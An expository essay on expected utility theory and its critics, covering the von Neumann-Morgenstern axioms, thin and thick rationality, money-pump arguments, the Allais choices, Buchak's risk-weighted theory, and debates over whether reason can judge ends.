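# Human decisions in social context: reasons, norms and the limits of expected utility theory

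## What expected utility theory says and why it is called thin

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome to represent the agent's preferences. Economists use the theory to model markets, political scientists apply it to voting and legislatures, and philosophers debate whether it captures what it means to act rationally. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the core idea in 1738. The modern form dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few conditions on preferences.

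Critics of expected utility theory and many of its users call it thin, meaning that it leaves out whether a person's ends are worth having, why she has them, and what the people around her expect of her. Someone deciding whether to keep an awkward promise usually considers all three. Philosophers, economists and sociologists disagree about how much these omissions matter to an account of human decisions.

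### The axioms and the representation theorem

The theory starts from preference, a comparison between two options in which the agent either likes one better or is indifferent. The options, called prospects, are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss that costs you €10 on heads and pays you €20 on tails is a prospect. An agent who wants money will prefer it to a gamble with the same two outcomes but a two-thirds chance of losing.

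Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests on four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents them as three, because it combines completeness and transitivity into a single "ordering" axiom. In plain words:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. She never finds two prospects simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R.
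- Continuity (also called the Archimedean axiom): if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that probabilities cannot offset it.
- Independence: if she prefers P to Q, then she also prefers a gamble that has P as one of its prizes to an otherwise identical gamble that has Q in that place.

The representation theorem concerns anyone whose preferences satisfy all four. For such a person there is a utility function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she likes prospect P at least as much as prospect Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high. If P yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

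V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The proof starts with preferences and derives numbers from them, and the agent never has to calculate anything.

Suppose Ines can spend Saturday walking in the hills, which she would like best, at the cinema, or at home with nothing to do, which she would like least. We can set the utility of the hills at 1 and of home at 0. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between the hills and home is as good to her as the cinema. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of the hills, the cinema has a utility of 0.6. A coin toss between the hills and home has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so she would choose the cinema for certain instead. The axioms give the same answer without arithmetic. The cinema is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the hills, which is better than a 0.5 chance, so by transitivity the cinema is better than the toss.

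The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary, like the zero and the unit on a thermometer. Utilities of 20, 26 and 30 would represent Ines's preferences equally well, because the toss would have an expected utility of 25, still below 26. A utility of 0.6 therefore does not measure pleasure, and nobody can compare it with another person's 0.6.

In ordinary life, people are rarely given the probabilities of outcomes. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases such as bets on an election, where the agent has to supply her own probabilities. He showed which preferences allow an observer to represent her as having a utility function and personal probabilities, or degrees of belief. The axioms don't all have equal standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats completeness as closer to a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and several rival theories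 of choice under risk, including prospect theory, drop the independence axiom.

### Consistency, self-interest and means-end reason

The axioms concern only the consistency of preferences. They do not say that people pursue their own interest, though the two ideas are often confused. A mother who always puts her child's welfare above her own can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a man who would ruin himself to hurt a rival. In *Rationality*, the economists Blume and Easley (2007) call the insistence on self-regarding preferences "a matter of style, rather than an axiom of rationality". They add that preferences about other people can model racism as readily as altruism, which is a reason not to think that the theory becomes morally attractive once selfishness is removed.

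Some of the confusion comes from the word "self-interested". *Sociological Rational Choice Theory* (Hechter and Kanazawa 1997) requires people in its models to be "self-interested, not selfish", and allows that a self-interested person may be a complete altruist. Self-interest here means pursuing whatever one values. Expected utility theory does not need to assume self-interest in the usual, narrower sense of concern for one's own good.

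The representation theorem also doesn't establish that all practical reasoning is about means to ends, a view that people attach to the theory and philosophers trace to David Hume. On this view, you can reason about how to get what you want but not about what to want. Blume and Easley do count it as a working assumption of economists that rationality is only instrumental, meaning that it consists in taking suitable means to one's ends. But a philosopher can accept every axiom as a condition on rational preference and still hold that some preferences that satisfy them all are contrary to reason. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences might also care mostly about strangers and believe that she reasoned her way to caring about them, and the theorem doesn't imply that she is mistaken.

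### Two readings of utility

People have long disagreed over what Ines's 0.6 stands for. On the behavioural reading, it summarises her choices. Savage wrote in this spirit when he said, loosely, that a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when only those two were available. The purest version is Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1930s, in which the economist observes what people buy, checks whether the purchases are consistent, and writes down a ranking that fits them. Its defenders like that an economist who works only from choices has fewer chances to slip in her own guesses about what people want.

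If "the cinema has higher utility" just means that Ines would choose it, then its higher utility cannot explain why she chose it. Blume and Easley also point out that an observer who knows that someone has chosen consistently from one collection of menus (sets of options to choose from) can infer nothing about what she will choose from menus outside that collection.

On the mentalist reading, utility represents a state of mind that causes the choice. For example, an investor buys a share because she believes its price will rise and wants to be richer. Blume and Easley think that economists praise the behavioural reading but use the mentalist one, and their argument seems right. Economists want to explain how markets coordinate people's motives, so their explanations have to include motives. A common compromise grants that beliefs and desires exist but treats choices as the only acceptable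 evidence of them, partly because people report their own motives badly.

How serious the charge of thinness is depends on how expected utility theory is read. Read as a summary of behaviour, the theory leaves out reasons on purpose. But if it claims that desires cause choices, it is natural to ask where those desires came from and whether they are any good. A theorist who explains behaviour by appealing to mental states has little justification for refusing to answer.

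### Thin and thick

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known statement of the distinction in *Sour Grapes* (1983, since reissued by Cambridge). In its first chapter, *Rationality* (2016), he borrowed the word "thin" from the political philosopher John Rawls. Thin rationality is consistency among a person's beliefs, among her desires, and between those beliefs and desires and the action they are her reasons for. It rules out contradictions but does not otherwise assess the beliefs and desires. Elster contrasted it with "broad" rationality, which requires beliefs that fit the available evidence and desires that are rational in some substantive way. He linked the first requirement to judgment. He admitted that the second was hard to define and proposed autonomy as the nearest equivalent, meaning that a desire should in some sense be the person's own. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice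 Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observed that Elster usually kept the thin theory as his reference point and departed from it only in deliberately limited steps.

The terms "thin" and "thick" have a different origin, for which Hechter and Kanazawa cite the political scientist John Ferejohn. As they explain it, a thin model places conditions such as transitivity on people's values but does not specify what those values are. A thick model specifies them in advance, most often by assuming that people want wealth, power or prestige. In *Rationality and Interpretation*, a study of parliamentary elections in early Stuart England, Ferejohn (1991) sought to reconcile explanations by rational choice with explanations by cultural meaning. He argued that each is incomplete, since it can at best rule out some patterns of action as inconsistent, and that each can partly make up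 for what the other lacks.

Elster and Ferejohn draw the line between thin and thick rationality in different places. Elster was asking when a person is rational, while Ferejohn was asking how much a social scientist must assume to explain what she does. A model in which everyone maximises wealth is thick by Ferejohn's standard, because it specifies a goal, but thin by Elster's, because it includes no view on whether wanting money above all else is autonomous or sensible. *Complementarity of thick and thin theories of the actor* (2016) uses "thick" more loosely, for the detailed accounts that pragmatist and ethnomethodological sociologists give of how people understand particular social settings. In all these uses, a thick conception of rationality includes something about the content of ends, the reasons for them or their social meaning.

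Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, defends the approach but calls the thin concept "nearly empty" and nearly useless for empirical research until someone fills it in. He was replying to Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, who had accused rational choice theorists of changing the goals in their models whenever the data went against them. Johnson answered that a modeller must specify goals, and that when a model fails she should revise the goals and keep the assumption of rationality. This fairly describes how research traditions work, but it also means that no single failure will ever count against the thin theory itself. Hechter and Kanazawa write that theorists can fit thin models to nearly any behaviour after the event, and that thick models are often "just plain wrong".

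Suppose that by "the hills" Ines means walking a dangerous ridge in a storm, for no purpose she can name. Her preferences are still consistent, so the theory gives no grounds for criticising her goal.

A utility function also does not record reasons. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, or that the agent treats as doing so. Ines may rate the cinema at 0.6 because she promised a friend she would go, while her brother rates it at 0.6 because his knee hurts. The same function represents both of them. If the friend cancels or the knee heals, they will behave quite differently, and the 0.6 gives no way to predict this.

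The remaining gap is social context. Decision theorists use "context" to mean the features of a choice beyond its material outcomes, such as the other options on the menu, how someone describes them, the roles of the people involved and the norms in force. In the standard theory, a person has a single ranking of options that holds in every context. Blume and Easley give the example of a hungry, well-mannered dinner guest who is offered a plate with three pieces of meat and takes the middle-sized one. If only the small and middle-sized pieces were left, he would take the small one to avoid grabbing the largest. His ranking of the same two pieces reverses when the largest piece is gone, yet most people would call his behaviour sensible.

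Economists do take some account of society. In game theory a player's beliefs depend on what others do, and Hechter and Kanazawa stress that norms and institutions enter rational choice models both as constraints on action and as results of it. But these models usually hold the agent's desires fixed, a restriction that Blume and Easley themselves call artificial. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a group of researchers and policymakers who want AI systems and institutions to serve human flourishing, makes a similar complaint about preferences as economists model them: other people cannot inspect them, they refer to no underlying notion of the good, and they leave out social context. A defender of revealed preference would dispute the first point, since choices do reveal how a person ranks her options, although they don't reveal her reasons for the ranking.

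### Describing people and advising them

Expected utility theory can be used descriptively, as a claim about how people choose, or normatively, as a standard for how they ought to choose. An objection to one use may not count against the other. Savage used it both ways, writing descriptive papers with Milton Friedman around 1950 and an openly normative book a few years later.

Experiments can test the descriptive claim, and since Maurice Allais's work of 1953, psychologists and economists have repeatedly found that people violate the axioms. A defender of the normative claim can reply that people also make mistakes in arithmetic. Blume and Easley complain that textbooks use a normative argument, the money pump, to support the descriptive premise that actual consumers have transitive preferences. The argument is that a trader could drain the funds of anyone whose preferences run in a circle.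 At most, this shows that such preferences would be foolish, not that consumers lack them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a further, prescriptive use, which is to give advice suited to a particular person's abilities. Such advice can differ from the normative standard, just as children learn to add without studying Peano's axioms, the standard for correct arithmetic.

### Norms and the prisoner's dilemma

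A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and, unlike a habit, hold one another to. People object when somebody pushes into a queue, but a neighbour who drinks tea when everyone else on the street drinks coffee has done nothing wrong.

Norms matter most when people who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders agree to exchange goods by post. Each can cooperate by sending the goods or defect by sending an empty box, and neither learns the other's choice until the parcels arrive. The table gives the payoffs in euros, with the row trader's first.

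| | Column trader cooperates | Column trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row trader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row trader cares only about her own euros. If the other trader cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns her more whatever he does, so her beliefs about him make no difference to her choice. Let q be the probability she assigns to his cooperating, and let her utility equal the euros she receives. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 3q, and defecting has one of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is higher by 1 + q. He reasons the same way, so both send empty boxes and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only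 his own.

This result requires both the four axioms and the assumption that each trader cares only about her own takings. Now suppose that both traders belong to a guild whose members hold one another to honest dealing. The numbers in the table stay the same, but sending an empty box now breaches a norm, and either trader may well see that as a reason to send the goods.

Clements and Hauptmann think that rational choice theorists cannot properly account for this. They draw on Rawls's distinction between the rational, a person's capacity to pursue her own good, and the reasonable, her sense of what is right or fair. They argue that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments often express the reasonable, and that the theorists misread this as another way of pursuing one's good because they put the rational first. The objection works against anyone who makes self-interest part of the definition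 of rationality. It is weaker against the axioms alone, since a fair-minded trader may prefer an honest exchange to cheating an honest partner, and once her utilities reflect that preference, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. But her utilities would look the same if she were honest out of fear of the guild.

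## Do consistency arguments show that we must maximise expected utility?

Anyone who treats expected utility theory as a standard of rationality has to give a reason to satisfy its axioms, because the representation theorem doesn't provide one. The usual defence is a money-pump argument, which is meant to show that an exploiter could lead someone who violates an axiom, through choices she prefers, into a loss she could have avoided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms in roughly this way.

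### Trading in a circle

Gustafsson's opening example goes back to the 1950s. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. Two other contracts lie on his desk, for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant one, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. Between the full professorship and the assistant post the gap is $1,000, and there she prefers the money. Her preferences run in a circle, and the dean can charge her for each step around it:

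- She holds the full professorship and pays $20 to swap it for the assistant post.
- She pays $20 to swap the assistant post for the associate post.
- She pays $20 to swap the associate post for the full professorship.

She is back where she started with $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

Gustafsson admits that this version is not very convincing. The candidate loses money because she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the end. She can see that if she swapped into the associate post, she would then pay to get the full professorship back, and would end up in her original job $60 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant post, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She has spent $20 on a job she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

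Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on people who look ahead. In the dean's office, the dean would first ask the candidate for $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refused, he would offer her the associate post in exchange for it, without a fee. If she refused that too, he would offer her the assistant post, again without a fee. She knows all this in advance. She would accept the assistant post if the meeting got that far, so she would take the associate post when he offered it, because she prefers it to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship to that even at a cost of $20, so she pays. But she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by turning down all three offers. Unlike earlier pumps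 for people with foresight, this one does not depend on how she would behave after making a mistake, because her payment ends the meeting.

Gustafsson lists what the argument assumes. In plain words:

- She reasons backwards, and she trusts herself to choose rationally later, at least at points she can reach without a mistake.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
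- If she prefers one thing to another, there is some fee, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay to have it.
- What it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what she can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- The sequence of offers is possible.
- If some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

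The final assumption addresses the objection that hardly anyone will meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks that whether you are rational should not depend on whom you happen to meet, and he does not claim that circular preferences do people much harm in practice. A candidate who foresees what the dean will do and changes her preferences is not a counterexample, because her preferences are then no longer circular.

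She could also resolve to refuse every offer, but when the dean offered her the assistant post, she would have to turn down a job she preferred to the one she had. Even without the dean's offers, if all three contracts were available at once, she would prefer another contract to whichever one she signed. So the case against circular preferences looks strong.

### Options that a person cannot compare

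Completeness is harder to defend, and Gustafsson needs it for his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose that Ines can have one of them and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she would probably still have no preference. If so, she has a preferential gap, meaning that she likes neither option at least as much as the other, perhaps because the two are "on a par", as the philosopher Ruth Chang puts it.

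Ines prefers the egg with a dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), and she cannot compare the album (B) with either. She starts with A-plus. Somebody offers her B in exchange, and she can accept without acting against her preferences because she does not prefer A-plus to B. He then offers her A for B, and she can accept that too for the same reason. If she makes both swaps, she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had kept A-plus, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

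But Ines did not have to make these swaps. Thornley proposes that people with preferential gaps never take anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, once Ines has given up A-plus, she may keep B but may not take A, so she avoids the loss.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that she looks ahead and her strict preferences are transitive. If it did, she would have turned down X and then faced a choice between Y and Z, preferring Y to Z. The policy would rule out Y because she prefers X to Y, leaving only Z. But by transitivity she would also prefer X to Z. Everything she could get by giving up X would then be worse than X, so with foresight she would not have given it up.

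Gustafsson agrees that the two swaps do not force anyone to lose, and he constructs a longer money pump that is meant to force a loss. Ines begins with the egg. She can pay $1 to keep it and end the dealing. If she refuses, she is offered the same deal for $2. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album. If she refuses the swap, she must choose between keeping the egg and taking the album and paying $1. Sums this small never give her a preference between the egg and the album.

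Reasoning backwards, she sees that she might end up paying for the album, so it would be safer to take it free when she could. When the exploiter asked for $2, she would therefore in effect be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and she might choose either. So refusing to pay $1 could cost her $2, and it could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. If she is cautious, she pays the $1, even though she could have kept the egg for nothing.

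Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Ines would not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it for free, so she can safely turn down the first offer. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person can rely on such a policy.

Gustafsson objects that the policy makes Ines's choice depend on the past. Suppose that Ines has the album after giving up A-plus, and that a friend with the same preferences has just inherited an identical album. Someone offers each of them the egg. They have the same options, yet under the policy the friend may accept and Ines may not. A-plus is gone whatever Ines does now, so Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost, which by decision-tree separability should not affect her choice.

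This shows that it would not be irrational for Ines to take the egg at that moment. It is much weaker evidence that she would be wrong to refuse it. She does not prefer the egg, so by her own standards she loses nothing by refusing, and refusing keeps her out of the money pump. The candidate in the dean's office cannot escape without losing something.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and take Thornley's argument as a reason to doubt decision-tree separability. They add that many decision theorists don't require preferences to be complete, only that they could be extended into a complete and coherent set. Thornley asked whether advanced AI systems would come to satisfy the axioms, and took no position on whether rationality requires them.

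If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments that Gustafsson builds on it fail too. His case against circular preferences survives because it does not use completeness. His argument for continuity, which he himself calls "almost a money-pump argument", has a further weakness. His example is someone who would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get it, however small. An exploiter could charge her a fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of dying. That may be a bad bargain, but she gets something she wants for her money.

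### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from a set of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. His prizes were in francs, but most later writers use dollars. The four lotteries below pay according to which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
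| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, since L1 makes them rich for certain and L2 has a 1% chance of paying nothing. Many of the same people prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. If expected utility theory is right about someone who prefers L1 to L2, then

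u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers L4 to L3, then

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever the three utilities are.

In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so by independence they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. A person who prefers the sure million should choose L1 and L3, and a person who prefers the gamble should choose L2 and L4. Someone who chooses L1 and L4 is letting tickets 12 to 100 affect their choices.

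### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

A defender of expected utility theory can call the Allais preferences a mistake, or redescribe the outcomes so that winning nothing in L2 includes the regret of having passed up a sure million. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that the preferences are reasonable and the theory is too strict. She thinks a rational person may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble, as well as how good and how likely each one is.

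Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, begins by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The formula starts with the value of the gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible step up, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. The risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, determines the weights. A cautious person's r gives most probabilities less weight than their actual value, as r(p) = p² does. A person with r(p) = √p would seek out risk. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility, so Buchak's theory permits every preference that the standard theory permits and many others.

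If r(p) = p² and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, L1 is worth 1. L2 offers a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than L1. L3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The cautious person therefore chooses L1 and L4, as many people do. With the same utilities, the expected utility of L2 is 1.09, so an expected utility maximiser would choose L2 over the certain $1 million.

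Gustafsson argues that a sequence of choices can money-pump anyone with the Allais preferences, and the argument does not assume completeness. Suppose such a person will get L2 if a coin lands heads and L3 if it lands tails. Once the coin has landed, an exploiter will offer to replace L2 with L1, or L3 with L4, for $2. She will accept either exchange, so she can foresee that she faces a coin toss between L1 and L4, less $2.

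But a toss between L1 and L4 gives the same chances as a toss between L2 and L3: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The exchanges will leave her overall prospects unchanged and cost her $2. If the exploiter offers at the start to go away for $1, she will pay him, although she could have kept her original coin toss for free by refusing every offer. Her paying him requires only that she prefer losing $1 to losing $2 when the chances are the same, and Buchak's theory requires that preference too.

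Gustafsson cites two answers to money pumps of this kind from Buchak's book. The first is that a person can plan at the start to refuse all the offers and then carry out the plan, even if she would prefer to trade once the coin has landed. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to act against what you prefer, all things considered, at the moment of choice. The second answer is that if the person cannot make her later self refuse, she never had the option of keeping the toss for free, and paying $1 is the best she can do. Gustafsson accepts that paying may be rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they made the free option unavailable.

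If the payment is excusable because she had no better option, then so is the $20 that the candidate pays the dean. A defender of Buchak who still wants to rule out circular preferences must distinguish the two cases in some other way, and can do so because the risk-weighted formula gives every gamble a number. A person who follows the formula therefore always has a best available option, or several tied for best, whereas the candidate has no best contract.

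Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, make a separate criticism. The Allais table lists $1 million as a final outcome, but anyone who wins it still has an uncertain life ahead, so the prize is itself a gamble. They argue that Buchak's theory should apply to these larger gambles, and that on one natural way of setting them out, the model in her book favours risk in the Allais choices. This is awkward for her because the Allais preferences were a main reason for adopting the theory. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, replied to them and to a critique by James Joyce.

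### Consistency and the content of preferences

Even if all these money pumps worked, they would not show that people should be self-interested. Gustafsson defines the fee as a loss in any respect that the person cares about, so it need not be money, and he sees nothing irrational in giving money away if you do not want more of it. If the director of a charity had circular preferences among three vaccination programmes, an exploiter could get her to give up doses meant for other people's children. She would then have a reason to make her preferences consistent, but no reason to care more about herself.

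Money pump arguments also do not count against cruel aims, such as those of a man who would ruin himself to hurt a rival. This is part of why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They think it unnecessary because a person with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, and because for many utility functions the calculations would take impossibly long. They think it insufficient because the theory does not explain how people reason about what to prefer, or distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. One can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising some utility function.

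According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is not necessary for rational preference but holds that it is sufficient. She need not disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about the vengeful man, because his preferences can have a rational structure even if he has no good reason for wanting what he wants.

Gustafsson's defence of consistency depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably want. A person could escape his money pumps by caring, for its own sake, about keeping to her plans or not being exploited. He answers that it is irrational to care about either in that way, and he acknowledges that this restriction departs from a purely formal theory of choice. Plenty of people who take pride in sticking to their plans would reject this restriction.

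## Can reason judge ends as well as means?

When Gustafsson calls it irrational to care about keeping to one's plans for its own sake, he is criticising an end. On the Humean view of practical reasoning, we cannot criticise ends by reason alone, because they come from desire. A desire can still be foolish in a derivative way, if it rests on a false belief or gets in the way of something the person wants more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains why this view worries moral philosophers. If rationality is only instrumental, a person can ignore morality without being irrational when it does not serve their ends.

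Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that a passion or an action, being neither true nor false, cannot be contrary to reason. As Finlay (2023) points out in *Against All Reason*, this rules out even a rational requirement to take the means to our ends. Modern Humeans usually accept that requirement. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, divides their position into two claims. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that reasons pass from ends to means, so that someone with a reason to be in Rome by noon has a reason to catch the early train. The second, which Kantians reject, is that reasons begin in contingent states of mind such as desires.

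### Why people are Humeans

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) gives the best-known argument for starting from a person's motives. Williams argued that if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for him to act for that reason, which would then help explain his action. But nothing explains a person's intentional action unless it connects with something that moves him. So he has a reason only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from the motives he already has. Williams's example was Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. On Williams's view, the family may wish that Owen were different, but they are wrong that he has a reason to enlist.

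Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, replied in 1986 that the argument requires only that reasons can move people who are thinking rationally. If reasoning can produce a new motive, as Kant believed, moral reasons meet this requirement. Williams's argument ties reasons to motives, but it leaves ends open to criticism because he had a broad idea of deliberation. He counted loyalties and habits of evaluation among a person's motives, and he allowed that imagination could create new desires and remove old ones. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* even lists him among philosophers who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

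The view also seems to need very little metaphysics. Hampton (1992), in *Rational Choice and the Law*, cites J. L. Mackie, who thought that objective values would be too "queer" to exist and noted that science had never found any. Desires, by contrast, are ordinary facts about minds. Hampton objects that a requirement to take the means to one's ends is also a norm, so anyone who accepts it cannot reject moral norms just because they are norms. The chapter *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science* in her posthumous book *The Authority of Reason* (1998) extends the point to science, whose methods also depend on authoritative norms of reasoning. A chemist who ignores the evidence against her hypothesis is reasoning badly even if she does not want to know the truth.

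Other people are attracted to the Humean view because it seems to respect differences between people. Hampton discusses the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who wanted to justify markets and laws by showing that they serve each person's interests, whatever those are. Coleman thought that people disagree too much about questions of value for a stable society to depend on settling them, though he did not deny that these questions have correct answers. But Hampton notices that he also praised markets for embodying autonomy, which is a moral value, and that he passed over Hobbes's absolute ruler without arguing that such a ruler would provide less stability. Respect for other people's aims is a good reason not to impose ends on them, but it gives little support to the view that no end is unreasonable, since a tolerant person can believe that her neighbour is wasting his life.

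### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

The main objection comes from Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997. Her argument against Humeans runs roughly as follows:

- A principle can guide a person only if she could fail to follow it.
- If her ends are just whatever she pursues, she cannot fail to take the means to them, because any apparent failure shows that she was pursuing something else.
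- A Humean must therefore distinguish her ends from what she is actually going to pursue.
- He can say that her ends are what she has reason to want, or that they are what she "really" wants, even when something else tempts her.
- If they are what she has reason to want, reason already judges ends. If they are what she really wants, he must add that she ought to pursue those things and resist the temptation, which also goes beyond a principle about means.

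Korsgaard concludes that reason cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires some ends.

Her worry about principles that nobody can violate is a serious problem for the behavioural reading of utility. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then pays to go back to the Jacuzzi. An observer who recorded only his payments could not tell him apart from the candidate who let the dean move her around a circle of contracts, even though Arnold is just enjoying his evening. If preferences are nothing more than choices, a story like Arnold's can always explain what someone chose, so nobody ever fails to maximise utility.

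Hubin's solution is to give up the behavioural reading. He describes Amelia, who above all wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she believes it will help, but only standing up to her mother would. A Humean can advise her to stop pursuing harmony because it does not serve her end. The Humean can even advise her to give up that end if she keeps spending time on a hopeless relationship and loses everything else she values.

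This leaves the question of why Amelia's wanting something gives her any reason to pursue it. Hubin answers with a comparison to law. A statute is valid if lawmakers enacted it as the society's most basic legal rule requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, just as nobody can ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. People simply accept the rule. Similarly, Hubin says, an action is rationally advisable when it stands in the right relation to what the agent values, and her values are brute facts that reason does not need to justify.

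The reply clears Humeans of incoherence, but it means, as Hubin openly accepts, that he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons that, in his sense, their values give them. Calling an action "irrational" is then rather like calling it "illegal in France". It describes the action by the standards of one system, and someone can fully understand the description without caring about it.

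Hampton argues in her book that instrumental reasons already involve objective authority. Suppose Ines intends to keep her job, knows that she must get up at six to keep it, and stays in bed. She is irrational whether or not she also wants to be efficient. So the norm she violates applies to her independently of her desires, which is the feature Humeans find mysterious in morality.

James Dreier, writing in the same 1997 collection as Korsgaard, agreed that this norm cannot rest on a desire. Suppose we gave Ines a new desire to take the means to her ends. She would still have to take the means to satisfying that desire, which is what she fails to do. Dreier compared her to the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's story, who accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion until someone adds a premise saying that it follows. Without the instrumental norm, a person could not act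 for reasons at all. Without a moral principle she still could, so we can ask what reason she has to adopt one. Dreier thus gives Humeans a principled ground for accepting one norm that doesn't depend on desire and doubting the others, but they must give up the claim that their view contains no such norms.

Finlay thinks that even this concedes too much. He argues that nobody can violate the instrumental norm, because intending an end already includes intending whatever one believes necessary for it. On his view, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has abandoned his resolution, at least for the moment, or has deceived himself about what it was. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) argues that addicts lose control first and only then invent the excuse that this one time doesn't count. Her account fits people who call themselves idiots while reaching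 for the lighter, although Finlay could answer that by then they only wish they had given up.

### Do the axioms belong to means-end reasoning?

Even a Humean who has answered Korsgaard cannot assume that expected utility theory is just a precise version of his view. Hampton argues that the theory's axioms require more than a fit between means and ends. Means-end reasoning concerns how to achieve an end that someone has, but the axioms also apply to her preferences among things she wants for their own sake. If she prefers one way of life to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, she violates transitivity, even though she may not have chosen a bad means to any of them.

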